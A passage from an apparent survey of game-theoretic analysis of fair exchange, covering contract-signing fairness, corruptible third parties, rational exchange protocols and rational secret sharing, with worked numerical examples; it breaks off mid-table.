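Defining what it means to convince Charlie proved difficult. Kremer and Raskin (2002), in *Game Analysis of Abuse-Free Contract Signing*, found ambiguities in the original definition and proposed a stronger one. According to Kähler and colleagues, however, they still decided by hand, for each protocol, which messages would convince him. Kähler and colleagues wanted a general test, but evidence does not expire. Alice can show Charlie the same promise after the exchange has ended, so he can never be sure that she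 still has the power to choose the outcome. Their definition therefore requires only that she has or had this power and, as far as Charlie can tell, might still have it. Under this strict standard, the contract-signing protocol of Asokan and colleagues is open to abuse and that of Garay and colleagues is not.

### The advantage over a signer who waits

Abuse-freeness hides Alice's power to choose the outcome but does not remove it. Chadha and colleagues asked whether any protocol could remove it. In their terms, a signer has a resolve strategy if it can obtain the other's signature whatever the other does, and an abort strategy if it can ensure that the exchange never succeeds. A signer that has both at the same time has an advantage. In a fair protocol both parties end with the same outcome, and the signer with the advantage chooses which one.

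They proved that in every fair, timely and optimistic protocol, an optimistic signer at some point gives the opponent an advantage, whichever of them sends the first message. An optimistic signer is one who waits for the other party's reply before going to the third party, even when the protocol allows going at once.

To see why, suppose Bob is the one who waits, and consider a run in which both follow the protocol and neither contacts the third party. Alice cannot get Bob's signature without his help at the start, but she has it at the end, so at some step she first gains a chance of getting it without his help. That step must be a message from Bob, because if she could gain the chance by a move of her own, she would already have had it.

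Just before Bob sends this message, timeliness lets Alice end the exchange through the third party, even if he stops responding. She cannot yet get his signature without him, so she can only force an abort. She can still do so after he sends the message, because it goes to her rather than to the third party and she can ignore it. Only a request from Bob to the third party could stop her, and he is waiting for her reply. She can also get his signature by continuing the protocol, so she has both strategies.

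In the protocol of Asokan and colleagues, this message is Bob's promise. If Alice is the one who waits, it is her own first message, because Bob can then either resolve immediately or ignore her and let the exchange lapse.

Chadha and colleagues illustrate the problem with a stockbroker who offers shares at a fixed price and, once the buyer has committed, watches the market before answering. Suppose she offers 1,000 shares at $50, and the price is equally likely to move to $49 or $51 while the buyer waits. At $49 she buys the shares in the market, completes the sale and makes $1,000. At $51 she tells the third party that the buyer never replied, and it aborts the exchange. Her expected profit and the buyer's expected loss are both $500, although the protocol is fair in both cases. The buyer has given her a free option, the right to trade at a fixed price without the obligation to do so.

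The buyer could shorten the option by resolving as soon as he has committed. But if every buyer did that, the third party would handle every trade, and the protocol would lose the benefit of being optimistic. If buyers wait longer, the third party handles fewer trades, but the option becomes more valuable.

Kähler and colleagues studied a model in which an abort request and a resolve request can reach the third party at the same moment. In both protocols, giving priority to the abort request puts the responder at a disadvantage, and giving priority to the resolve request puts the initiator at a disadvantage.

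The theorem applies to protocols that make no essential use of chance. In *Computationally Sound Analysis of a Probabilistic Contract Signing Protocol*, Aizatulin, Schnoor and Wilke later designed a protocol that uses random choices to achieve balance (neither signer gains an advantage) even if an adversary can delay messages to the third party. Its gradual structure resembles that of Ben-Or and colleagues' protocol.

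### What a party can force

Chadha and colleagues use games and strategies, but their games have no payoffs to show which outcomes a signer prefers. They model a protocol as a tree of all its possible runs. A strategy for Alice removes some of the moves she controls, and it succeeds if every remaining run ends as required.

Kremer and Raskin take a similar approach, using a model in which all players move at once. According to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, *Game-Based Verification of Contract Signing Protocols*, each player picks a set of possible next states, and the system moves to the state that all the sets have in common. If Alice requests an abort, for example, her set contains every next state in which the request is on its way, whatever Bob and the third party do in the meantime. A logic for such systems can express what a player or a group can force. Fairness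 for Bob then means that Alice has no strategy for reaching a state in which she holds a contract and he can no longer obtain one. In *A Game-Based Verification of Non-Repudiation and Fair Exchange Protocols*, Kremer and Raskin (2003) used a program called Mocha to check such claims automatically.

Some protocols, such as that of Garay and colleagues, let an honest signer choose among several moves. Chadha and colleagues note that for such protocols it is not enough to prove that the signer has some successful defence, because the signer may choose a permitted move that loses.

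Jamroga, Melissen and Schnoor (2013) remark in *Defendable Security in Interaction Protocols* that Kremer and Raskin's method models neither incentives nor rationality. Later verification work adds these as players' preferences. The omission does not matter for complete fairness, which does not depend on payoffs.

Alice's advantage is her power to complete or cancel the contract while Bob waits. With the payoffs in the first table, she will always complete it, so this power does not harm Bob. But if she receives a better offer in the meantime, she can cancel, and he loses the contract. An analysis of strategies without payoffs shows that Alice has this option, but not how much it could harm Bob, which depends on how the payoffs may change.

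### A third party that can be bought

All these guarantees assume an honest third party. Asokan and colleagues wanted a dishonest one to be at least detectable. In their contract-signing protocol, the third party signs every abort token and replacement contract, and it should never issue both for the same exchange. A cheated signer who can produce both has proof of misconduct. Shmatikov and Mitchell found no reachable state in which a cheated signer lacked this proof, provided that the third party eventually answers every request and the cheated signer learns of the other signer's contract.

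The protocol of Garay and colleagues has a version meant to offer the same protection. In *Finite-state analysis of two contract signing protocols* (2002), Shmatikov and Mitchell found that a careless or corrupt third party could still cause abuse or unfairness in this version without the victim being able to prove it. For example, suppose Alice has obtained an abort, and Bob then tries to resolve by sending the third party his converted signature. The third party returns an abort token to Bob but passes his signature to Alice, who adds her own and has a complete contract. Under the protocol's dispute rules, that contract overrides Bob's token, and nothing in it shows that the third party was involved.

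In *Risk Balance in Exchange Protocols* (2007), Torabi Dashti and Wang let Alice and Bob each pay a cost c to compromise the third party, which is not a player, as in the model of Buttyán and Hubaux. Later studies of bribed block producers on blockchains also treat corruption as something a participant can buy.

Each item is worth g to its owner and ρg to the other party, where ρ > 1. A completed exchange therefore gives each party a net gain of (ρ − 1)g. If Bob compromises the third party, Alice loses something worth a to her and ρa to him. If Alice compromises it, Bob loses something worth b to him and ρb to her. In each cell below, Alice's payoff comes first.

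| | Bob is honest | Bob compromises the third party |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | (ρ − 1)g, (ρ − 1)g | −a, ρa − c |
| Alice compromises the third party | ρb − c, −b | ρb − a − c, ρa − b − c |

Suppose g = 10, ρ = 2 and c = 30, so that an honest exchange gives each party 10, and the protocol exposes Alice to a loss of only 2 but Bob to a loss of 25. Alice compromises the third party because doing so gives her 2 × 25 − 30 = 20. Bob loses 25, so their payoffs differ by 45. Retaliating would leave Bob worse off, because he would spend 30 to get something worth 4.

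Torabi Dashti and Wang call a protocol risk-balanced if the difference between a and b is less than (1 − 1/ρ)g, which is 5 in this example. They prove that the game then has a Nash equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the two payoffs differ by less than (ρ − 1/ρ)g, here 15. The bound does not depend on c, so the designer needs to know g and ρ but not how hard the third party is to corrupt. The proof assumes that both signers face the same values and costs.

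The bound limits the gap between the parties, but not how much either can lose. If a and b are both 25, the protocol is perfectly balanced. Each signer still gains by compromising the third party, whatever the other does, so both pay 30 and end with 50 − 25 − 30 = −5, whereas an honest exchange would have given each of them 10. Compromising the third party would have to cost more than 40 to keep them honest.

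Their example of uneven risk is a protocol that tells Alice and Bob whether they both know some secret, without revealing it to a party who doesn't know it. Alice sends the third party a hash of her one secret, Bob sends hashes of all of his, and the third party announces whether there is a match. If Bob compromises the third party, he can test one secret of Alice's. If Alice does, she gets all of Bob's hashes and can test guesses against them for as long as she likes.

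Their remedy makes every test depend on Bob. For each exchange he picks a new secret exponent, raises each of his secrets to it, and sends the third party hashes of the results. Alice has to ask him to do the same to her secret, which she first disguises with a random factor so that he does not learn it. A stolen list is then useless for further guesses unless Bob cooperates, so each party risks one piece of information. The risks are equal if both value that piece equally. The hashing is essential because Alice knows the public exponent that reverses Bob's secret one and could otherwise use it to recover every secret on the list.

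## 1997–2009: Rational exchange, where cheating is possible but does not pay

Without a third party, there is nobody to bribe, but two parties cannot achieve complete fairness on their own. Rational exchange therefore guarantees only that a party does not benefit from cheating, as Buttyán, Hubaux and Čapkun explain in *A Formal Analysis of Syverson's Rational Exchange Protocol* (2002).

### Splitting the goods and the payment

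One way to make cheating unprofitable is to divide a sale into small deliveries and payments. In *Unenforced E-Commerce Transactions*, Sandholm (1997) orders them so that at every point both the supplier and the buyer gain more from completing the sale than from leaving. The method builds on *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1995). It is called unenforced exchange because no court or third party has to enforce the deal.

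Suppose Alice agrees to write ten reports for Bob for $80. Each report costs her $6 to write and is worth $10 to him. Alice will write the next report only if the money still due exceeds her cost of writing the remaining reports, and Bob will make the next payment only if the remaining reports are worth more to him than he still owes. At the start he expects $100 worth of reports for $80, so he pays the first instalment.

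| Bob pays | Still due | Alice's cost for the remaining reports | Alice then delivers | Value to Bob of the reports still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $19 | $61 | $60 | 3 reports | $70 |
| $18 | $43 | $42 | 2 reports | $50 |
| $12 | $31 | $30 | 1 report | $40 |
| $6 | $25 | $24 | 1 report | $30 |
| $6 | $19 | $18 | 1 report | $20 |

With two reports left, the schedule breaks down. Alice will write the ninth report only if Bob still owes her more than $12, the cost of the last two. Once he has the ninth report, he will pay only if he owes less than $10, the value of the tenth. No amount satisfies both conditions. Smaller instalments reduce the problem but do not remove it, because whoever makes the last transfer gets nothing in return. Both parties can foresee this, and if Bob knows that Alice will not write the last two reports, he has no reason to make the payment before them. By the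 same reasoning, he has no reason to make the first payment.

Anyone who leaves must therefore lose something, such as a good reputation or future business. The sale can go through if leaving would cost Bob $8. He pays $6 before the ninth report and $6 before the tenth, and then owes $7 with no more reports to come. He pays that too, because leaving would cost him more. Without the instalments, the loss would have to be much larger. If Bob paid the whole $80 in advance, Alice would keep writing only if leaving would cost her more than $60.

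A fast algorithm can find a suitable order of deliveries, if one exists, when the value of each delivery does not depend on the others. Otherwise, no algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time. Sandholm later included a planner for such exchanges in eMediator, an electronic commerce server.

The schedule works only for the costs and values used to compute it. If a report actually costs Alice $7, she takes Bob's first $19 and leaves, because the remaining $61 would not cover her $70 in costs. The method also needs goods whose parts have value on their own, so it does not help with contract signing, where half a signature is worth nothing.

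### Syverson's three messages

Syverson's *Weakly Secret Bit Commitment* (1998) introduced the term "rational exchange" and a protocol that does not divide the item. Unlike an ordinary commitment, a weakly secret one hides its contents only for a time, because anyone can break it with an amount of computation between known bounds.

Suppose Alice sells Bob some investment advice that is useful for one day:

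1. Alice picks a fresh random key and encrypts the advice with it. She sends Bob the ciphertext, a description of the advice, a weakly secret commitment to the key, and her signature on all three.
2. Bob checks the signature and the description. He replies with his payment, a copy of Alice's message, and his signature on both.
3. Alice checks the reply and sends the key, a copy of Bob's message, and her signature on both.

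Suppose the advice cost Alice $2 to prepare and Bob pays $5 for it. The advice is worth $8 to him today and nothing tomorrow, and breaking the commitment takes two days. If Alice sends an encrypted text that does not match the description, a court will fine her $50.

| What happens | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the protocol | 5 − 2 = 3 | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| Bob stops after the first message | −2 | 0 |
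| Alice withholds the key after Bob pays | 5 − 2 = 3 | −5 |
| Alice sends garbage and Bob pays | 5 − 50 = −45 | −5 |

Bob gains nothing by keeping his money and breaking the commitment, because the advice is worthless by the time he can read it. The commitment still protects him if Alice sends garbage, because after two days he can break it, decrypt the text and show a judge the message she signed. His remaining risk is that she takes the payment and never sends the key. She has already spent the $2, so she would neither gain nor lose by doing this.

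Buttyán, Hubaux and Čapkun (2003), in *A Formal Model of Rational Exchange*, explain when the protocol is unsuitable. If the advice keeps its value, Bob's best strategy is to wait and break the commitment. If Alice gives up something of value only when she reveals the key, her best strategy is to withhold the key. In the example, she would then get 5 by staying silent and 3 by replying.

As in gradual release, the protection also depends on the speed of Bob's computers. If they can break the commitment within the day, he gets the advice for free.

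### The parties and the network as players

Buttyán and colleagues wanted exchange protocols for wireless networks in which mobile devices relay one another's messages. These devices may have no connection to a third party, and gradual release would use too much bandwidth and battery power. Buttyán and colleagues modeled protocols as games to compare rational exchange with fair exchange.

The players are Alice, Bob, the third party if there is one, and the network. In each round, every active party sends messages, waits or quits, and then the network delivers everything sent in that round. The parties may send any message that they are able to produce and that the protocol could accept at some point. The protocol is a set of strategies, one for each party. The third party and the network must follow theirs. The model represents cryptography only by rules such as "Bob cannot send Alice's signature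 unless he has received it", so the definitions need no exception for lucky guesses.

A party's payoff is its gain minus its loss. The gain is u⁺ if it obtains the other's item, the loss is u⁻ if it loses control of its own, and each is otherwise 0. The model requires only that u⁺ > u⁻ > 0. For u⁺ = 5 and u⁻ = 2, the four possible payoffs are 5, 3, 0 and −2, as in the first table of Alice and Bob's contract.

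The two main definitions are:

- **Fairness.** For every strategy of Alice, if Bob follows the protocol and Alice's gain is positive, then Bob's gain is positive too. The same must hold with the names exchanged.
- **Rationality.** The strategies that the protocol prescribes for Alice and Bob are a Nash equilibrium, and no other Nash equilibrium gives either of them a higher payoff.

The definition of rationality includes the second condition because a game can have several equilibria, and without that condition a party might hope to reach a better one.

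### Why fairness implies rationality

Besides effectiveness, the theorem assumes that the protocol is gain closed and allows safe back-out. In a gain-closed protocol, a party loses control of its item if the other party obtains it. Safe back-out means that a party who quits before doing anything else loses nothing.

Suppose a protocol is fair and has these properties. If both parties follow it, each gets u⁺ − u⁻. The only higher payoff is u⁺, which Alice gets only if she obtains Bob's item and keeps control of her own. But if Bob follows the protocol, fairness guarantees that he gets her item whenever she gets his. Because the protocol is gain closed, she has then lost control of her item, and her payoff is again u⁺ − u⁻. She therefore gains nothing by deviating, and the same argument applies to Bob.

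No other equilibrium is better for either party. In such an equilibrium one party, say Alice, would get u⁺, and Bob would lose his item without getting hers, which would leave him with −u⁻. Bob could get at least 0 by quitting at the start, so his strategy would not be a best response, as equilibrium requires.

The proof does not depend on the sizes of u⁺ and u⁻, so a fair protocol remains rational for all payoffs that satisfy the assumption. The model excludes cases where Bob has received a better offer or enjoys seeing Alice lose. Groce and Katz's warning does not apply here because the first case is excluded.

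A protocol can be rational without being fair, and Syverson's is an example. It is not fair, because Alice can take Bob's payment and withhold the key, but Buttyán and colleagues prove that it is rational. Alice could get more than 3 only by receiving the payment without either giving up the advice or paying a fine. Bob pays only after receiving her signed first message, and whatever she puts in it, she either gives up the advice or pays the fine. Bob could get more than 3 only by getting the key without paying, or by getting it before the third round, because the advice is worth more earlier. He can do neither, because Alice sends the key only after he pays, and the three messages take three rounds.

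This proof assumes a reliable network, which delivers each message within a fixed time. Buttyán and colleagues then let the network hold messages back, and required the protocol to remain an equilibrium whatever the network did. Syverson's protocol fails this test. If the network delays the key until Bob gives up, he has paid $5 for nothing even though neither party cheated, and he would have done better to stay out. Buttyán and colleagues suggest that the protocol might still suit two neighbouring devices that communicate directly, and leave open whether any rational exchange protocol can work without a limit on delays.

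### Replaying the first message

The equilibrium proof covers a single exchange between Alice and Bob. In *Cryptanalysis of Syverson's Rational Exchange Protocol*, Alcaide, Estevez Tapiador and colleagues (2008) found weaknesses that Syverson and later analysts had missed. In *Rational Exchange Protocols*, Alcaide Raya (2008) describes three attacks that exploit Alice's first message not naming its recipient.

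In the first attack, Bob forwards Alice's message to Carol, a third customer, while pretending to be Alice. Carol checks Alice's signature, which is genuine, and sends her payment to Bob. He does not have the key to send her, so he disappears. By the time Carol can break the commitment, the advice is worthless. She cannot blame Alice, who never dealt with her.

In the second, Bob completes an honest exchange and then resells the item. Alcaide Raya's example is an access code for a televised football match. Bob sends Carol the first message from the earlier exchange, takes her payment and passes on the key. Carol can watch the match, but Alice may accuse her of watching without a licence.

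Alice carries out the third attack herself by sending the same signed garbage to many customers and collecting a payment from each. A court can fine her only once for one message, because she can claim that the other customers got their copies from the first victim. With the numbers above, she loses $45 if she cheats one customer. If she cheats 26, she collects $130 and pays a $50 fine, which leaves her $80, compared with $78 from dealing honestly with all of them. A penalty much larger than the value of one sale is therefore not enough to deter her if she can spread it over enough sales.

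The repair puts Bob's name in the first message, under Alice's signature. Carol will then reject a message addressed to Bob, so Alice has to sign separate garbage, and risk a separate fine, for every customer. Alcaide Raya supports the repair with a proof in BAN logic, a formal system for deriving what each party is entitled to believe about the messages it receives. The proof shows that each party can recognise a message as new, but does not cover attackers who interleave two simultaneous runs.

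The earlier proof was correct for its own game, but that game left out these attacks, which were profitable. An equilibrium rules out profitable deviations only among those the model includes. Buttyán and colleagues excluded parallel runs, and every party in their model starts with an empty history, so nobody has an old message to replay. Their game also does not include Carol.

### When Bob does not know what Alice will do

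Bob's decision to pay is easy if he is sure that Alice will send the key. Alcaide Raya adds two doubts. Let α be the probability that Alice's first message is a forgery that Bob cannot detect, perhaps because of an undiscovered flaw in the protocol, and δ the probability that she sends the key. Paying is worthwhile for Bob if

δ(1 − α) > u⁻/u⁺,

where u⁻ is the price and u⁺ the value of the advice to him in the third round. In the example the right-hand side is 5/8, or 0.625. If α is 0.1, he should pay only if he thinks Alice will send the key with probability above 0.69. If the advice were worth $5.50 to him instead of $8, he should not pay even if he were certain that she would send it. In place of Alice's honesty, δ can also stand for the reliability of the network, which replaces the all-or-nothing assumption about delivery with a number.

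Even when α is 0, the protocol has more than one equilibrium. In one, both parties follow it. In another, both quit at the start, since neither gains by being the only one to take part. In a third, Alice always sends the first message, Bob pays with probability 0.4 and Alice sends the key with probability 0.625, which gives both an expected payoff of 0. Both do better by following the protocol than in either alternative, but Bob cannot tell from the equilibrium condition alone which equilibrium Alice is playing.

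Alcaide Raya concludes that quitting is the only equilibrium for any α above 0. The third message carries Alice's signature and would be evidence of a forgery, so withholding it protects her from the fine, and if she never sends it, Bob never pays. But this conclusion depends on giving Alice a single probability of sending the key, whether or not she has cheated, even though she knows which message she sent. Suppose she is able to forge with probability 0.1, forges whenever she can, and sends the key whenever her first message was genuine. Bob then expects 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 from paying, so he pays. Alice gets 5 when she can forge and 3 when she cannot, and neither party gains by changing strategy.

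Games like this, in which one party has private information, are called Bayesian games. Each player has a type that determines its payoffs, and the other players know only the probability of each type. In Alcaide Raya's Bayesian version of Syverson's protocol, Alice may be honest or dishonest, while Bob is always honest. As before, an honest Alice gains nothing by withholding the key. A dishonest Alice counts the advice as lost only if she reveals the key, so her payoff is 5 for withholding the key and 3 for sending it.

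Let θ be the probability that Alice is honest. Bob adds up the probability that Alice sends a genuine first message and then the key over both of her types, and pays if the total exceeds 0.625. The appropriate solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player chooses the best action given its beliefs at every point and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule as messages arrive.

Here Bob learns nothing about Alice's type from the first message, because the dishonest type also sends genuine advice to avoid a fine and cheats only at the third step. If the honest type always sends the key, Bob's total is θ. At θ = 0.8 he expects 0.8 × 8 − 5 = 1.4 and pays, despite a one-in-five chance that Alice is dishonest and cheats him. At θ = 0.5 he expects −1 and refuses, and an honest Alice, who foresees this, does not spend $2 on preparing the advice. The possibility that the seller is dishonest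 can thus prevent a trade that would have benefited both parties.

### What the parties must still know

In a Bayesian game, Bob does not need to know Alice's payoffs, but both parties must still know the possible types, the payoffs of each type and the probability θ. This must be common knowledge, meaning each party knows that the other knows it, and so on. Alice has to predict whether Bob will pay before she prepares the advice, so she needs to know his price threshold and his estimate of her honesty. Bob has to rely on the size of the fine, the time it takes to break the commitment and how fast the advice loses value.

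An error in θ can be costly. If Bob believes that 80 per cent of sellers are honest when only half are, he expects to gain $1.40 per exchange but loses $1 on average. He would also be wrong to pay if the list of types omitted one he might meet, such as a competitor who would accept a fine to make him lose money. A reputation system can improve the estimate if sellers keep their names and deal repeatedly, but not if a cheater can return under a new name. A designer can look for protocols that need less of this information, although later work on secret sharing proved that some protocols cannot work without known payoffs.

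## 2004–2009: Rational secret sharing and its dependence on known payoffs

Secret sharing splits a secret among several parties so that a large enough group can recover it and a smaller group learns nothing about it. Recovering the secret is an exchange, since each party reveals its share in return for the others'. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers studied when a designer can build a protocol for this exchange without knowing the parties' payoffs.

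In Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme, a dealer picks a random polynomial f of degree m − 1 with f(0) equal to the secret, and gives party i the value f(i). Any m shares determine the polynomial, while m − 1 shares leave every secret equally possible. Suppose the dealer wants Alice and Bob to be able to recover the number 7, but only together. Working modulo 11, the dealer picks f(x) = 7 + 3x and gives Alice f(1) = 10 and Bob f(2) = 2. Together they compute 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Alice's share alone is consistent with every secret from 0 to 10, since each secret corresponds to a different slope. The dealer can sign the shares so that the parties can detect false ones.

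### Why rational parties keep their shares

The usual analysis assumes that at least m parties are honest and will publish their shares. In *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (2004), Halpern and Teague assumed instead that each party wants first to learn the secret and second for as few others as possible to learn it. They let all parties broadcast simultaneously, so nobody can see the other shares before sending their own.

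Even then, nobody has a reason to broadcast. Suppose there are five parties and three shares are enough. If fewer than two of the others broadcast, Alice can't recover the secret whatever she does. If more than two do, everyone recovers it whatever she does. If exactly two do, she recovers it either way, but by staying silent she keeps it from the two who broadcast. Silence is never worse than broadcasting and sometimes better, so it weakly dominates broadcasting. "Everyone broadcasts" is a Nash equilibrium here, because everyone still recovers the secret if one party stays silent, but it requires all five to choose a weakly dominated strategy.

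When two parties need both shares to recover the secret, broadcasting is not even an equilibrium. Suppose each party values learning the secret alone at 10, learning it together at 3, and any other outcome at 0. If Bob broadcasts his share, Alice gets 3 by broadcasting hers and 10 by staying silent.

Halpern and Teague proved that longer protocols do not help if everyone knows a limit on their length. Nobody sends anything useful in the last possible round, so nobody has a reason to do so in the round before, and so on back to the start. Formally, they repeatedly delete every weakly dominated strategy, which leaves only strategies equivalent to doing nothing. The result also covers the exchange of secrets between two parties, and every published protocol they found for this had a known limit.

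### Rounds that may not be real

A protocol can avoid this result by hiding from the parties which round matters. In Halpern and Teague's protocol for three parties, each party privately flips a coin that shows 1 with probability α. The parties then jointly compute whether the number of 1s is odd, without revealing the coins. If it is odd, those who flipped 1 broadcast their shares. A party who flipped 1 then knows that the others either both flipped 1 or both flipped 0. Staying silent would let it learn the secret alone in the first case, but would expose it and end the protocol in the second. With payoffs of 10 and 3, a party does better by broadcasting than by staying silent as long as α is below about 0.395. The parties learn the secret only when all three flip 1, so the protocol takes about 17 rounds on average at α = 0.39.

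Halpern and Teague believed that no such protocol could work for two parties, because they assumed that at some point a party must knowingly send a useful share. Gordon and Katz (2006) found this gap in the argument and gave a two-party protocol in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) independently found the same gap in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*.

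Gordon and Katz's protocol repeats the following steps:

1. With probability β, the dealer gives Alice and Bob shares of the real secret. Otherwise they get shares of a dummy value, which both would recognise as invalid once they had put the shares together. One share alone does not reveal which it is.
2. Both broadcast their shares at the same moment.
3. If the shares give a valid secret, the protocol ends. If they give a dummy, the dealer starts a new round. If one party stayed silent, the other never broadcasts again.

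If Alice stays silent, she learns the secret alone with probability β and otherwise never learns it. Following the protocol gives her 3. She therefore has no reason to cheat if

10β + 0 × (1 − β) < 3,

which means that β must be below 0.3. At β = 0.25, cheating is worth 2.5 and an honest run takes four rounds on average.

Suppose the designer assumed that learning the secret alone is worth 10 to Alice and set β at or just under 0.3, but it is actually worth 20 to her. Cheating earns her 20 × 0.3 = 6, twice what she gets by following the protocol. Bob gets nothing whenever she cheats, because she either learns the secret alone or ends the protocol before anyone learns it.

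The designer needs only an upper limit on the payoff, not its exact value. Setting β at 0.0029 is safe against any lone payoff up to 1,000, but honest parties then need about 345 rounds on average. Even an upper limit can be hard to find, because a party may not know how much it values a secret before seeing it, and a party that does know may gain by giving a false figure.

### Lists of possible secrets

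A dealer who must take part in every round could simply hand out the secret directly. Gordon and Katz therefore replaced the dealer with a joint computation by the parties, which produces fresh shares of either the real secret or a dummy in each round. Kol and Naor, in *Games For Exchanging Information*, objected that this brings back a last round. The number of rounds has no limit, so with some tiny probability the protocol will run long enough for a party to break the encryption used at the start. From that round on, the threat to stop cooperating no longer deters anyone from defecting, and the backward argument applies again.

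They also proved that two parties cannot have an exact equilibrium if the dealer draws the shares from a finite set and then leaves. Under such a protocol, the parties can eventually recognise a point after which everyone will learn the secret, and from then on nobody has a reason to send anything. Their own protocol therefore uses shares that are lists with no maximum length.

One version of their protocol does not need simultaneous messages. The dealer writes a list of possible secrets with the real one at a random position. One party gets the whole list and the other gets only the entries before the real one, but neither knows whose list is longer. The dealer draws a random sending order for each round and gives the long list to whichever party sends first in the round of the real secret. In each round, the parties send their next entries in that order. The real secret is the entry sent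 in the first round in which only one entry arrives.

Suppose the secret is 7, Alice's list is 4, 9, 1, 7, 3, 8, and Bob's is 4, 9, 1. After three rounds Bob has nothing left to send. Alice goes first in the fourth round and sends 7, because she can't tell whether it is real. Bob stays silent, and both conclude that the secret is 7. If Alice had stopped earlier and guessed, she would probably have been wrong and would have lost her chance to learn the secret. As before, β is the chance that a given round is real, and the dealer has to set it according to the payoffs. Bob could try to bluff in the fourth round by inventing an entry, but authentication tags on the entries make this almost certain to fail. Because the bluff could still succeed, the protocol is an equilibrium only up to a tiny possible gain from deviating.

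Kol and Naor noted a weakness in their protocol. Suppose Bob goes first in the second round and sends 9. Alice has a 9 to send in reply, but she stays silent, so Bob takes 9 for the secret. Alice knows it is false because she still has an entry, whereas the party who sends second in the real round has none left. She never learns the secret herself, and Kol and Naor assume that no rational party would give up learning it to mislead the other.

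Asharov and Lindell (2009), in *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational Secret Sharing*, consider this assumption too strong. A competitor who acts on false information may damage its own reputation, and Alice may value that damage more than the secret. Suppose the damage is worth 4 to her and learning the secret together is worth 3. She then waits for a round in which she is second and still has an entry, and stays silent in that round. If no such round comes, she still gets 3.

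### An equilibrium for every payoff is completely fair

Asharov and Lindell asked whether one protocol could work for all values of a payoff, a property they call utility independence. They write U⁺ for a party's payoff when it alone learns the secret, U when both parties learn it, U⁻ when neither does, and U⁻⁻ when only the other party does. The payoffs decrease in that order, and none is negative. A protocol is U⁺-independent if, with the other payoffs fixed, it remains an equilibrium for every value of U⁺ greater than U.

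Their first result is that a U⁺-independent protocol for two parties is completely fair, even against malicious parties who do not care about payoffs at all. The proof is short. Suppose the protocol is an equilibrium for every U⁺ but is not completely fair. Then some efficient adversary, playing Alice, can end up as the only one with the secret with a probability of at least 1/p, where p is some polynomial in the security parameter. Now let U⁺ = p(U + 1). The attack gives Alice an expected payoff of at least

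(1/p) × p(U + 1) = U + 1,

because no other outcome can take anything away. Following the protocol gives her only U, so the attack is a profitable deviation, and the protocol was not an equilibrium for every U⁺ after all.

For example, if an attack succeeds once in a thousand times and U is 3, raising U⁺ to 4,000 makes the attack profitable, because its expected payoff is then at least 4. Letting U⁺ alone vary is therefore enough to force complete fairness. In the earlier comparison, a limit on Alice's gain that holds for every U⁺ also limits Bob's loss.

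Such a protocol cannot exist when messages travel one at a time. If it did, two parties could jointly create shares of a random bit that neither knows and then use the protocol to recover it, which would give them the fair coin that Cleve's theorem rules out.

This argument does not cover simultaneous messages, which let Alice and Bob toss a fair coin by each broadcasting a bit at the same moment and taking the XOR. Asharov and Lindell therefore proved that case separately by counting rounds.

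### How the payoff sets the number of rounds

For this proof, β no longer stands for a probability that the designer chooses. It is a ratio of payoffs,

β = (U − U⁻⁻) / (U⁺ − U⁻⁻),

and if the two parties' ratios differ, β is the smaller one. Asharov and Lindell proved that in any two-party protocol that is an equilibrium and lets both learn the secret, the expected number of rounds is greater than 1/(8√β). This holds even with simultaneous messages.

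As in Cleve's proof, the argument follows what each party would output if the other quit. Suppose Alice stops in some round before sending her message, while Bob still sends his. She is then one message ahead. If her chance of knowing the secret exceeded Bob's by more than 2β, she would learn it alone with a probability above 2β, and her expected payoff would exceed

2β × U⁺ + (1 − 2β) × U⁻⁻ = 2U − U⁻⁻,

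which is more than U. In an equilibrium, her lead can therefore never be larger than 2β, and neither can Bob's.

For a long random secret, both parties start with practically no chance of guessing it. Each round can add at most 2β to that chance, so after i rounds it is at most about 2iβ. Let r be the expected number of rounds. At least half of all runs end within 2r rounds, and by then both parties must have the secret. Adding up the chances over those 2r rounds gives about 4βr², which must be more than ½. The full proof also accounts for details such as the chance that a run ends before the round in which the cheater planned to stop, and arrives at 1/(8√β).

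With U = 1, U⁻⁻ = 0 and U⁺ = 10,000, β is 1/10,000 and the lower bound is 1/(8 × 0.01) = 12.5 rounds. If U⁺ rises to 1 million, the bound rises to 125. If learning nothing is worth 0, Gordon and Katz's protocol takes over 10,000 rounds on average in the first case and over 1 million in the second. The bound does not show whether another protocol could come closer to 12.5 rounds in the first case.

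The bound does show that no single protocol works for every U⁺. With U = 1 and U⁻⁻ = 0 again, a protocol that lasts 100 rounds on average is no longer an equilibrium at U⁺ = 640,000, because the bound then requires more than 100 rounds. The same reasoning rules out any protocol whose expected length is a fixed polynomial in the security parameter.

### When a false secret is worth something

Asharov and Lindell also consider the payoff a party gets for making the other accept a false secret. A protocol that is an equilibrium for every value of this payoff must be correct, meaning that an honest party outputs either the real secret or nothing, except with negligible probability. The proof is the same as for U⁺, except that the deviating party gains by deceiving the other party instead of by learning the secret alone. Earlier protocols that use simultaneous messages already have this property.

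When two parties send one message at a time and each has more than a negligible preference for learning the secret alone, no correct protocol can be an equilibrium. In a correct protocol, a party whose counterpart quits outputs either the real secret or "nothing". Each party can therefore check in every round what it would output if the other quit at that point, and stop as soon as it sees the secret. With high probability, one party sees the secret before the other does, and by stopping there it becomes the only one who knows it.

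Asharov and Lindell show how to repair Kol and Naor's protocol if the designer knows how much a party gains by deceiving the other. They add fake rounds that only one party can recognise as fake. If the other party tries the deception in such a round, it is detected and its opponent outputs nothing. With enough fake rounds, the chance of a successful deception is too small to justify giving up the secret.

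### Spare shares remove the dependence

The impossibility for two parties arises because each needs the other's share, whereas larger groups can have spare shares. Abraham and colleagues used this to design protocols that withstand coalitions. They call an equilibrium k-resilient if no coalition of up to k parties can deviate together in a way that benefits any of its members. This rules out even deviations that help only one member, who might be controlling or paying the rest.

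Their results depend on how the coalition size k compares with the threshold m, the number of shares needed to recover the secret. The table gives these results for seven parties and coalitions of up to two.

| Condition, with n parties | Thresholds for n = 7, k = 2 | What the designer must know about payoffs | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
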